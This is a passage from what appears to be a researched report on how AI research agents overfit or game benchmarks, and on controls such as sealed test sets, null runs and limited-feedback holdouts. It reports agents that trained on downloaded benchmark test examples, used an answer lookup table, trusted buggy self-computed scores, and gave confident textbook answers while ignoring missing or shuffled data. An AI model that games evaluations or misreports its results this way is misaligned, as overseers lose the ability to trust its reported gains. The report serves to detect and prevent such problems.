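| Whether and how to adjust for gender | Whether and how to adjust for question type | 11.7% |
| Any two of three conditions, or all three | Any two of three model sizes, or all three | 12.6% |
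| The first two freedoms together | | 14.4% |
| The first three together | | 30.9% |
| All four together | | 60.7% |

None of the four freedoms looks like misconduct, but together they make a false positive more likely than not. *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) objects that filling a paper with false results would still not be easy, since at a rate of 60% two in a row would occur only 36% of the time. The objection is fair, but how much a second experiment helps depends on how much freedom the researcher has in it. A false result survives both experiments about 37% of the time if the researcher keeps all four freedoms in the second, and 3% of the time if the second has a single analysis fixed in advance.

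AI agents take these forking paths too. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Some agents had instructions describing a pro-immigration belief and others an anti-immigration one. Each fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then reported one of the 100. The two groups reached opposing conclusions, even on shuffled data in which immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes. The gap between the groups on the shuffled data was 40% as large as on the real data. On the real data, the gap was close to zero in the first round and widened as agents built on their own earlier results. These agents had no instruction to favour a conclusion. An agent searching for a better training method has a stronger push in one direction, because its task is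 to raise the score.

### Measuring the problem from the search log

A program can record everything an agent tries, which gives agents an advantage over human researchers. Miao and colleagues used agents' logs to see how unusual a reported result is among all the analyses the agents considered defensible. Of the analyses that human teams had reported on the same question, 13.5% fell among the most extreme 5% of the agents' analyses. This comparison is less useful for a search that keeps the highest score, since its winner is always at the extreme of its own log. For such a search, it is better to check whether a candidate that wins on some of the test items also does well on the rest.

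Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, developed a way to answer it for investors, who try many trading strategies on past prices (a "backtest") and keep the most profitable. The same steps work for a machine-learning search:

1. Make a table with a column for every candidate the search tried and a row for every test item.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
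3. Choose half of the blocks and find the candidate with the best score on them.
4. Rank that candidate against all the others on the remaining blocks. Divide its rank, counted from the bottom, by the number of candidates plus one, and call the result ω.
5. Compute λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is zero or negative if the candidate is at or below the median.
6. Repeat for every way of choosing half of the blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO, is the share of splits in which λ is zero or negative.

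Sixteen blocks give 12,870 splits. Finance papers call the blocks that pick the winner "in-sample", but *Learning the dynamics of technical trading strategies* (2019) warns that this does not mean the data a candidate was trained on. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) applies the procedure to trading strategies that a language model discovered, and its software enforces one column per trial. Leaving out failed trials would make the search look shorter than it was.

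Here is an invented log with four candidates and four blocks of 200 questions. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Candidate | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 71.25 |
| B | 69 | 73 | 70 | 68 | 70.00 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 74 | 70 | 69.75 |
| D | 68 | 69 | 70 | 72 | 69.75 |

The agent would report A. There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four. On blocks 1 and 2, A wins with an average of 72.5, but on blocks 3 and 4 it averages 70 and comes third, so ω is 2/5 and λ is −0.41. A also wins on blocks 1 and 4 and on blocks 2 and 4, and comes second on the remaining blocks both times. C wins two of the other splits and B wins one, and each time the winner comes last on the remaining blocks. The winner therefore falls below the median in four of six splits, for a PBO of 67%. If the candidates were equally good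 and their errors independent, the expected PBO would be about 50%, so there is no sign that the search found anything. If A had scored four points higher on every block, it would have come first on both halves of all six splits, for a PBO of zero.

The winning method can still be useful when the PBO is high. If 100 variants of a good idea all beat the baseline by ten points and hardly differ from one another, picking among them is mostly luck and the PBO will be near 50%. The PBO measures the choice between candidates. Investors have a separate measure for whether that choice makes money, which *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) describes as the probability that the in-sample winner makes a loss on the other data. For a machine-learning search, the equivalent is the share of splits in which the winner fails to beat the baseline on the other half, which is closer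 to what an engineer wants to know. The same paper criticises the PBO procedure for neglecting how strongly the splits overlap. The 12,870 splits all reuse the same 16 blocks, so they provide far less evidence than 12,870 separate experiments would.

A low PBO can be more misleading. The procedure treats the other half of the data as new, but an adaptive agent has usually seen scores that depend on both halves. In an extreme case, the majority vote built from random guesses has a false advantage spread across all 1,000 questions. If it were added to the log, it would score highest on the first half of nearly every split and rank first on the other half too, so the PBO would be close to zero even though the classifier is no better than a coin flip. A lookup table of leaked answers would also get a low PBO. A high PBO is still a useful warning, but a low one is weak evidence against overfitting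 unless the agent settled on its candidates before seeing any scores.

### Where the bounds stop

Dwork and colleagues assume that the test items are independent draws from one distribution, and their error bounds limit the difference between the score on those items and the average score over that distribution. A shortcut that works throughout the distribution, such as the most-frequent-answer rule on Wen and colleagues' mathematics data, therefore counts as true accuracy, and no calculation of how much luck contributed to the score would expose it.

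These calculations also keep the model fixed. Unlimited test items and seeds would give a method's exact effect under the proxy recipe, but its effect under the target recipe could still be zero, or larger than under the proxy. Even a perfectly measured PGR on the Qwen models would have given Anthropic's researchers no information about how strongly Sonnet 4 would lean towards one reply or the other.

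## Do people and AI agents overfit reused benchmarks in practice?

Machine-learning researchers have tuned their models on the same few public test sets for years. Under the worst-case formula for adaptive search, this reuse could have made the test sets useless, but two large studies from 2019 found little sign of overfitting. The evidence on AI agents is more recent and harder to interpret. Some agents got worse results the longer they searched, but they were also relying on poor-quality scores.

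### New test sets for two old benchmarks

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes how a team at Berkeley built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, after researchers had used both for almost a decade. The team drew new images from the original sources and copied the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. They then ran models from across the decade on the old and new images.

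Every model did worse on the new test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. Chance cannot explain this, because the new ImageNet set has 10,000 images, enough to keep sampling error to about one point either way.

The drop looks like overfitting, but overfitting should have hurt the newer models most, since their designers had more earlier scores to learn from. In an extreme case, newer models would beat older ones only on the old images. In fact the ranking hardly changed, and the newer models kept their lead. The best-fitting lines, in percentages, were

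new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 for CIFAR-10, and

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 for ImageNet.

A one-point lead on the old images therefore became a lead of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet ones.

The team favors the explanation that the new images were slightly harder. They had asked at least ten online workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, and recorded how many workers chose each image. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set when they built a test set from the images workers chose most often, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the original set's mix of easy and doubtful images. Both new sets came from the same pool of images, and the team had checked the labels by hand.

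The slopes are a little less conclusive than they look. A harder test can spread strong models further apart, because a model that scores 98% on the old images has almost no room to pull ahead there. This could hide a small loss from overfitting. The team also points out that adaptivity might lower every model's score by about the same number of points, which would leave the ranking unchanged. This is plausible because a published model is often the best of several versions that its designers tried. But the effect of selection alone should be small. At 75% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 old test images, the best of 100 equally good versions would gain about half a point by luck, whereas the models' scores dropped by 11 points or more.

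Selection does more harm when some developers do more of it than others. If some privately test dozens of versions on a leaderboard and publish only the best, while others submit once, the ranking will favour the first group even if nobody tunes a model to the test items. A study of published models is poorly suited to detecting this because it has no record of the discarded versions.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

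Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of harder new images because the site normally splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide who wins. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

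In all but one of the 34 competitions that used accuracy as the metric, public and private scores rose together. If competitors had badly overfitted the public examples, their private scores would have stalled while their public scores kept rising. The top 10% of submissions showed some signs of mild overfitting, but the effect was typically less than one point. In the four competitions with the most submissions, gaps between public and private scores that were too large to be chance were least common among teams' first submissions and most common among the top 10%. Overfitting would produce that order, although choosing the top 10% by public score also picks out lucky submissions.

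The most popular of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public examples. If the submissions had been a fixed list, the bound σ√(2 ln K) would limit the expected excess from luck to less than half a point. The worst-case rate for adaptive search, √(k/n), is about 38 points, ignoring constants. Competitors who used their scores to plan the next attempt overfitted far less than that. This is less reassuring for an agent with 1,000 test items, where luck alone can add several points.

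Five of the accuracy competitions had unusually large gaps. One had a flawed split, another used brain recordings from only seven people, and in the other three, the public or private part of the test set had between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Competitors could lose the competition by overfitting the public examples, which gave them a reason for caution that an agent may lack.

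### Similar models make similar mistakes

The similarity between models explains part of this resilience. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compares 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counts how often both are right or both are wrong on the same image. On average, this happened for 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models' mistakes were independent. For two models with the average accuracy of 75.6%, that implies an error correlation of about 0.6. By the √(1 − ρ) rule, the expected excess is then about a third smaller than for independent models.

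The paper also calculates how many models people could test on ImageNet before a score was likely to be off by more than one point. The standard bound allows 257,397 models, and one that accounts for the similarity between models allows about four times as many. Both figures assume that nobody chose models based on earlier scores. For adaptive search, the paper proves a large improvement only if a fairly small set of models resembles every model the researcher might have tried, which is hard to check. Similarity is probably only one of several reasons people have overfitted so little.

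Models from automated searches over training settings and network designs were also very similar to each other. Agents that write their own code may produce more varied candidates, especially if people encourage variety, as Anthropic's researchers did by giving their agents different starting directions. Variety helps an agent find something new, but it also makes the candidates' scores more independent, which raises the chance that one of them scores well by luck.

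### Agents that got worse with more time

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested agents on 22 past Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. An agent won a medal if its final model would have placed high enough among the human competitors. Each agent had 24 hours and scored its candidate models by five-fold cross-validation. It trained on four fifths of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. It then submitted the candidate with the highest validation score.

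One agent's validation scores rose throughout the day, while its test set results levelled off and then fell slightly. Three agents were also run for 90 hours. One used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that sometimes returns to less promising candidates in case they lead to better ones. Its medal rate began to fall after about 50 hours. Another agent, which always worked on its current best candidate, reached a medal rate of about 53%, six percentage points above the best 24-hour result, before it also declined. Validation scores kept rising while these medal rates fell.

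Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting. As further evidence, they report that choosing each agent's final candidate by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. For two of the four agents, this was as large as the gain from using test scores throughout the search, and for the other two it was more than 60% of that gain. The searches had evidently produced good candidates that the agents failed to pick.

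The figure of 9 to 13 points overstates the problem, though, because the experiment used the same test scores to choose the candidate and to decide whether it won a medal. An agent might have 50 candidates whose true quality lies exactly on the medal threshold, so that each has an even chance of a medal. If the agent picks one by validation score, it wins half the time. If it picks by test score, it wins almost every time, provided the candidates' errors are independent. The difference would be nearly 50 points without any overfitting. The measured gain combines better selection with this kind of luck, and the experiment does not separate them.

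The decline in the long runs is better evidence that something went wrong, because test scores played no part in choosing those candidates. Equally noisy scores would not explain the decline, because the top scorer among 1,000 candidates would still be, on average, at least as good as the top scorer among 100, even though its score would be more inflated. The winner gets worse only if the search is fitting the validation examples or some scores are much less reliable than others.

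Scores could have been unreliable here because each candidate came with its own evaluation. Suppose one candidate in a hundred has a bug that makes its score far too high. The chance that the agent has produced at least one such candidate is about 10% after ten attempts and 95% after 300. The bugged candidate then stays at the top, and an agent that always improves its highest-scoring candidate will spend the rest of its time on it.

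### The AIRA2 experiment

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this explanation with AIRA2 on 30 Kaggle competitions. They gave every candidate in every run the same 80/10/10 split, hid the labels of the search and selection sets from the agents, and computed all the scores with a separate program. In the comparison runs, the agents instead made their own splits and reported their own scores, as in the earlier study.

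The results, as average percentiles against human competitors, were as follows.

| Hours of search | Fixed, hidden evaluation | Agents' own evaluation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The standard error of each percentile is about four points. (The paper's text gives the benefit as 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, which does not match its own table.)

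The researchers blame noisy evaluation rather than overfitting, partly because the selection set made so little difference. They add that candidates chosen by search score kept improving on the test data, whereas overfitting to the search set should have made them worse over time. They attribute the noise to lucky splits and scoring errors, including bugs that produced a perfect validation score regardless of the data.

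The three-hour results support this reading. Overfitting builds up as an agent reuses the same examples, so a protocol that prevents it should help little at first and more later. The benefit was already 16.5 points after three hours, which suggests that the agents' own scores were misleading from the start.

The comparison runs are weaker evidence of the decline. Between 24 and 72 hours, the average percentile fell by half a point, well within the error, and the share of runs that won a medal rose slightly, from 46.5% to 47.5%. These agents seem to have stopped improving, whereas those in the earlier study clearly got worse.

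The argument also has a gap, because the agents that showed no overfitting were working under the new protocol, which may have prevented it. An agent that can see the labels can tune a model to them directly, which is much harder with only a score. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, that score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This result shows that agents can overfit when the labels are visible, but not that the agents in the AIRA2 comparison did, since nobody gave them such an instruction.

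The experiment changed the splits, the visibility of the labels and the scoring program at once. It tested only the separate selection set on its own, and that made little difference. The most useful extra run would keep the fixed split and the outside scoring but let the agents see the labels. If results still improved for 72 hours, memorisation would be an unlikely cause of the earlier trouble. If they stalled, hiding the labels would account for much of the improvement. Another run could hide the labels but draw a new split for each candidate, to measure how much harm inconsistent splits do on their own.

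Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute. How soon depends on how agents use their scores. The researchers estimate that on slow tasks, an agent that waits for each experiment to finish tests between 1 and 20 candidates a day. At that rate, eight such agents would test at most 480 in three days. With ten times as many candidates, the bound on the expected excess would rise by only 17% for a list fixed in advance, but the worst-case error would roughly triple for a search that adapts to its scores. A 72-hour experiment with no noticeable overfitting doesn't show which of these two cases a longer search would resemble.

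Hiding the labels also helps little if the answers are public. The researchers ran the same system on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems in five of the 11. One was the FinQA lookup table. On another task, all three winning runs had downloaded and trained on examples that the benchmark used as its test set. The six clean results came mostly from tasks where the agents trained models from scratch, such as predicting the properties of molecules.

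### Validation and test gains across six agents

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents under a single evaluation system. Each of the 18 tasks asked an agent to improve an existing machine-learning method, such as one for learning from very few labelled images. All the agents used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and had 100 attempts per run. They saw only validation scores. At the end of a run, the system tested the version with the best validation score once on held-out data. Each agent ran three times on each task, for a total of 324 runs.

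The table shows the average improvement on the test data and the average gap between the validation and test improvements. Both are fractions of the distance between the worst and best possible scores, so on a task measured by accuracy, 0.05 means five percentage points.

| Agent | How it searches | Test improvement | Validation–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search with notes on past attempts | 0.193 | 0.025 |
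| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the score improves | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | Improves its best candidate and repairs failed ones | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves several groups of candidates | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Tries a list of ideas one by one | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.040 |

Every agent's average gain on unseen data was several times its average gap, so the improvements were not just overfitting to the validation set. Karpathy's Autoresearch had a gap in the middle of the range, even though it accepts any change that raises the validation score, however slightly, and should therefore collect changes that scored higher by chance.

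The gaps are weaker evidence of overfitting than they seem. Zou and colleagues report absolute gaps, so a test gain that is larger than the validation gain counts the same as one that is smaller. Noise alone produces such gaps. If a model is right 70% of the time, its accuracy scores on two separate sets of 1,000 items differ by about 1.6 points on average, or 0.016 on this scale. Some of the gaps in the table may be little more than noise. Runs with larger gaps also did not have significantly different test gains, as expected if the gaps were mostly noise, though this does not rule out mild overfitting.

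The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On a task about making a language model forget certain facts, every agent scored at least 0.79, while on one image-recognition task none gained more than 0.014. A gap of 0.03 would matter little on the first task but would be larger than any agent's gain on the second. A signed gap for each task, measured at several points during the search, would be much more informative. If agents were overfitting, the validation gain would pull further ahead of the test gain with more attempts.

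### New items from the same source

Nearly all of these studies test whether a score holds on new items from the same distribution. Kaggle's private examples usually come from a random split of one dataset, and so do the AIRA2 selection sets. Some of Zou and colleagues' tasks test a model on an unfamiliar kind of image, but the agents knew from the start that this was the goal. The rebuilt image benchmarks accidentally shifted the distribution a little, and a small change in how people selected the images lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Models kept their leads over one another despite that change. This is encouraging for machine-found methods, because their gain over a baseline is what matters.

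However, the Berkeley team and Kaggle both tested finished models on new examples. But a training method found by an AI also has to work when someone uses it to train a different model, perhaps on different data, as in Anthropic's production attempt.

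## Which controls show whether a gain is real on the testbed itself?

A machine-found method is worth checking on the old model before anyone tries it on a new one. This usually takes little compute, because testbeds are small by design. In the invented case B, scoring the method once on new examples from the same source would have made the three later experiments unnecessary. Each available control misses something, so an engineer will normally need several.

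### Fresh seeds

To find out whether a lucky seed produced the gain, an engineer can freeze the winning method, train it several times with new random seeds, do the same for the baseline, and compare the two averages. The method's average should exclude the run that won the search, because the agent chose that run for its high score. If the gain disappears, it was mostly seed luck, but a gain that survives could still come from leaked answers or from fitting to the test items, because the new models are tested on the same items.

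The number of runs depends on how much the score varies from run to run. If the standard deviation is s and the true gain is δ, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level when each method gets

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × s²/δ²

runs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the 2 from comparing two noisy averages.

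Bertran and colleagues give rough values for s. On each of several tasks, they had three fresh agents build a model without advice, so the variation comes from the agents' choices as well as seeds.

| Task | Standard deviation (points) | Runs per method for a 1-point gain | Runs per method for a 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short texts | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income from census data | 1.4 | 31 | 4 |
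| Synthetic gene data | 4.2 | 277 | 31 |

When the formula gives only one or a few runs, it underestimates how many are needed, because the variation also has to be estimated from the runs. With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times the estimate, and the required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation. Ten runs of the baseline would narrow the range to roughly 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so it makes sense to do those first and then decide how many runs the comparison needs.

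Fresh seeds don't correct an unfair comparison. If an agent spent days tuning its method, the method may beat an untuned baseline on every seed and still be no better than a well-tuned baseline.

### A sealed test set, used once

A sealed test set shows whether the gain depends on the particular examples in the search set. After the agent has stopped and someone has chosen the final method, a separate program scores that method and the baseline on examples that were used in neither the search nor the choice. If the gain disappears, it was probably due to selection or adaptive overfitting, and if it remains, it is probably real for examples of this kind.

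Testing on sealed items works best with fresh seeds, with every new model scored on both the old items and the sealed ones. On the old items, the drop in score from the winning run to the new runs measures seed luck. The new runs' further drop on the sealed items measures overfitting to the old items.

*AIRA2* prevented agents from accessing its competition test sets in this way. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which has agents try to improve published scientific models, also denies the searching agent access to the test set. A second agent computes the final score with the benchmark's standard program, so a mistake in the first agent's scoring code can't affect the result. The protocol blocks shortcuts that agents had found in a pilot study on the original code repositories.

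A sealed set has to be large enough to detect the gain. If the method and baseline differ in correctness on a fifth of the items, detecting a gain of δ requires 7.84 × 0.2/δ² items, by the same reasoning as for seeds. That is about 3,900 items for a two-point gain and 15,700 for a one-point gain.

The examples in a sealed set can also be unusual. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) tested agents that build prediction models from disguised market data. In the practice period, 96% of valid runs had negative scores, but 98% had positive scores in all four rounds of the evaluation. Anyone who had used the practice period as a sealed set would have rejected almost every good model. Scoring an established method on the same period would have given some warning, because that method would probably have done badly too.

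Sealing does nothing about shortcuts like those on Wen and colleagues' mathematics and code data, which worked on out-of-distribution examples too.

The sealed set also stops being sealed once someone acts on the result. If the agent keeps testing methods on it until one passes, it has become a second search set. A team that expects to need several attempts could divide its spare examples into several sealed sets, but each would be smaller and so less able to detect a modest gain.

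### Repeating the search where there is nothing to find

A null run repeats the whole search under conditions in which no method can help, to measure how large an apparent gain the search produces anyway. One way is to shuffle the labels across all examples before splitting them into training and test data. On questions with two equally common answers, no method can then truly beat 50%. If the agent tries 700 methods on 1,000 items, selection alone would produce a best score of around 55%. A score of 68% would suggest that the agent had used earlier scores to fit the items, and a score of 95% would probably mean that it could see the labels.

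Another control is a dummy intervention, which leaves the data intact, so the baseline keeps its normal accuracy. The scoring program accepts each new method but ignores it, and returns the score of the baseline trained with a new seed. The best "gain" in this search estimates how much luck contributed to the gain in the real search. It is probably an underestimate, because copies of one baseline make more similar mistakes than 700 different methods would. An agent that reads its training logs might also notice that its code never ran.

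If the reported gain is 12 points in the real search and about four in null runs, luck is unlikely to explain the result. If it is about four in both, there is no evidence that the real search found anything. A close result needs several null runs, and each costs as much as the original search, which was about $18,000 in Anthropic's case. Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent costs even more.

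*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) used null runs on agents that analyse data to answer a question. The researchers gave 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, to GPT-5.2-Codex and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each dataset 100 times intact and 100 times with every column shuffled independently, which removes any relationship between columns. In both conditions, the researchers also made changes that should not affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns, hiding the column names or stating a strong belief that the answer was yes.

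They then applied two checks. The average answer on the real data had to be reliably above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data had to differ. For the second check, they calculated the overlap between the two distributions of answers,

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx,

which is 0 if the distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. They required a value below 0.2.

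Five datasets passed both checks. Another five failed both, but the agent may still have been right about them, because the correct answer may be no. On the remaining dataset, about schools, the average answer was 55.8, reliably above 50, but the overlap was 0.28, above the limit of 0.2. A user who ran the agent once and got a yes would not have known that it often gave similar answers on shuffled data. The limit is a choice, however, and this dataset would have passed at 0.3.

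An agent may also rely on what it already knows and ignore the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the data needed to answer scientific questions, and in 6 of 18 tasks the agents still got full credit in every run. On questions about marker genes, which identify cell types, agents reported the missing marker in only 24% of runs. When the researchers swapped labels, agents sometimes noted that the labels looked wrong but still gave the textbook answer. An agent searching for a training method might likewise write a confident report about an idea it knows from the literature, even when the labels are random. A comparison with a null run should therefore use scores from a separate program, not the agent's own conclusions.

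Null runs with shuffled labels are poor at detecting shortcuts, because shuffling destroys the shortcuts too. For example, the most-frequent-answer rule would be useless on shuffled mathematics data, so the null run would show no gain and the shortcut's gain in the real search would look genuine.

### Giving the agent less feedback

Agents need hundreds of scores to guide a search, so they cannot use a new set of examples for each score. They can instead reuse one hidden set, as long as very little about it is revealed to them. This helps prevent overfitting, whereas fresh seeds and sealed sets detect problems afterwards.

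*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The agent can use the training data freely, but a program controls access to the hidden set. For each method, the program compares the training and hidden-set scores. If they are close, it only confirms this, which reveals a single bit of information. If they are far apart, the method has overfitted the training data, and the program returns the hidden-set score with random noise added. The amount of noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits each example's effect on the output, so the agent can learn little about any one hidden example.

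With n hidden items, the program can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, provided that at most on the order of n² methods are overfitted. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) mentions this limit on overfitted methods and proposes an alternative. The limit could be a serious problem for agents that train neural networks. A large network often scores close to 100% on its training examples, so its training and hidden scores would nearly always differ noticeably, and almost every attempt would count towards the limit. The agent could avoid this by comparing the hidden score with the score on a second, visible set that it had not used for training.

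The Ladder, the method that Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, does not need a training score. It works as follows.

1. The program remembers the best score it has released so far.
2. It releases a new score only if the new method beats that record by more than a fixed step, such as one point, and it rounds the score to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise it repeats the old record.

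With a step of one point, the record can improve at most about 100 times, no matter how many methods the agent submits. This allows far fewer possible histories than if the agent saw every score. For k attempts on n items, the largest error in the record grows with (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) if the program releases every score. Ignoring constants, 700 attempts on 1,000 items give an error of 24 points for the Ladder and 84 for full scores. Ten times as many attempts would raise the Ladder's error by about 5% and more than triple the error for full scores. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is usually the one that matters.

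The Ladder can hide real progress. If the step is one point and an agent finds five changes that each add 0.4 points, it will see no improvement after any of them and may discard all five, although together they might have added two points. Blum and Hardt also describe a version that needs no fixed step and releases a score only if the improvement is statistically significant. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own system, but that competition had little overfitting to prevent.

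Several agents working on the same problem can weaken the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor has. Anthropic's nine agents shared their findings, so if each had had its own Ladder, they would have needed about nine times as many items for the same guarantee. A single Ladder that counted all their attempts as one search would be better.

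Bertran and colleagues reduce the feedback to one bit, which tells the agent only whether a new model is the best so far. Suppose the agent may make at most T attempts and must stop after a fixed number of improvements. With n hidden items, the score of the model at the j-th improvement is within

ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n), where N = C(T − 1, j − 1),

of its true value, except with probability δ. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

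N is the number of histories that could have led to this model. The first attempt always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier attempt to compare it with. The rest of the history depends only on which of the other T − 1 attempts produced the remaining j − 1 improvements. If the training data and random seeds are fixed, each history leads to exactly one model. The agent's possible models therefore form a list of N entries that someone could in principle have written down before looking at the hidden items, so the ordinary bound for a fixed list applies.

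Bertran and colleagues divide a total error probability of 5% equally among seven improvements, so δ is 0.05/7. With 50 attempts and 5,000 items, the formula gives the earlier figures of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. If the agent had seen its exact score each time, the error bound from the same argument would be about 21 points by the last attempt.

Even an error of 4.7 points is too large to confirm a one-point gain. Reducing the error at the seventh improvement to one point would take about 110,000 items. For classifiers with accuracy near 94%, a sharper version of the bound is about half as wide, which is still too wide for that purpose. The guarantee also holds only if the researchers fix the numbers of attempts and improvements before seeing the results.

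Bertran and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that limited feedback does little harm to the search. On all eight tasks, which ranged from census data to language modelling, agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well on unseen data as agents that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, the scores of the one-bit agents' models were within 1.9 points of their scores on unseen data. But the agents with full scores had not visibly overfitted either, so the experiment gives hardly any evidence that these agents needed limited feedback.

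### Rebuilding the method from a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues also tested whether a fresh agent could rebuild a method from a very short description. If the method's advantage comes from details of the hidden examples, those details should not fit in the description, so the rebuilt version should lose the advantage.

The experiment used three agents, all running on Claude Opus. An explorer searched for a good model, guided by its scores on a validation set (what this report calls a search set). A compressor read the explorer's records and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. Other agents could check the description for missing or ambiguous details up to four times. A reproducer then received only the description, the training data and some basic code. It had no access to the validation data or the explorer's code, and it was not allowed to search for better settings.

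The descriptions read more like shorthand than English. One for an image classifier lists the sizes of the network's layers, the learning rate, the batch size and a few other settings. A description of a small language model still worked at 16 tokens, but performance fell sharply at eight, which left no room for the batch size and some details of the architecture.

The explorers set 41 new records across the eight tasks. Reproducers given 32-token descriptions matched 38 of them, where a match means a validation result no more than 5% worse in relative terms. Reproducers given 64-token descriptions also matched 38. The three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the short descriptions left out details that mattered.

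The researchers gave reproducers an empty prompt on six tasks to check whether these results came only from Claude's existing knowledge of how to build a good model, rather than from the descriptions. The resulting models were about as good as the explorer's first attempt and never came close to its later ones, so the descriptions did carry useful information.

The researchers also applied the test to the explorers that they had pushed to overfit by showing them the validation examples. Some of these validation sets were smaller than before or contained wrong labels, and many explorers trained on them. Fresh agents tried to rebuild the models from 128-token descriptions. Of the 102 checkpoints, 38 were overfitted, meaning that the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. The fresh agents failed to match the validation result at all 38 of these and at 6 of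 the other 64.

The result is impressive, but the overfitting was deliberately crude. A model trained on the validation examples can't be rebuilt without them, however long the description. A more realistic agent would try hundreds of settings and keep the ones that happened to suit the validation set, and those settings might easily fit into 32 tokens. A lucky random seed, for example, takes only a few tokens.

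The thresholds are also generous. If the rebuilt model has an accuracy of 80%, the original can score up to 84% and still count as reproduced. The test could therefore miss three points of overfitting, as much as many of the gains that agents report. Some of the six apparent false alarms may have been real overfitting too mild to meet the 10% threshold.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where overfitting is presumably less common. If 50 of 1,000 checkpoints were overfitted, then at the rates in this experiment the test would flag all 50 and about 89 of the other 950, so only 36% of its warnings would be correct. A failed reproduction is a reason to score the method on sealed examples before anyone discards it, because the method may be sound but too complicated for a short description.

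The formal guarantee is weak too, because a 32-token description can take an enormous number of forms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the bound allows an error of about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their general bound is loose, since the descriptions come from a much smaller set of sensible choices. The guarantee also applies only to the rebuilt model, not the original.

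Pretraining could also undermine the test. If Claude had seen the validation examples during training, the explorer and the reproducer could both use that knowledge, and the short description would not prevent it. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the explorers improved gradually and the reproducers did worse with very short prompts. They suggest that datasets collected after the model's training would be a better test.

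A successful reproduction also does not show that a method will work elsewhere. A fresh agent could probably rebuild the EM posterior method from a description slightly longer than "correct the teacher's labels with the strong model's own opinions", but the method would still depend on a model whose opinions are informative. Even a shorter description, such as "pick the most common answer", does not show that a method will transfer.

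### Leaks, unnecessary parts and trivial explanations

Artefacts can survive all of these controls, so someone also has to examine how the method gets its score. In a leakage audit, a person or program checks whether the method used information it should not have had. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a digest entry written by AI models, summarises an October 2026 study of 220 data-science tasks. Most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, even with stronger models and more complex agent systems. Leakage was associated with higher reported accuracy, so an agent that keeps whatever scores best will tend to keep the solutions that leak.

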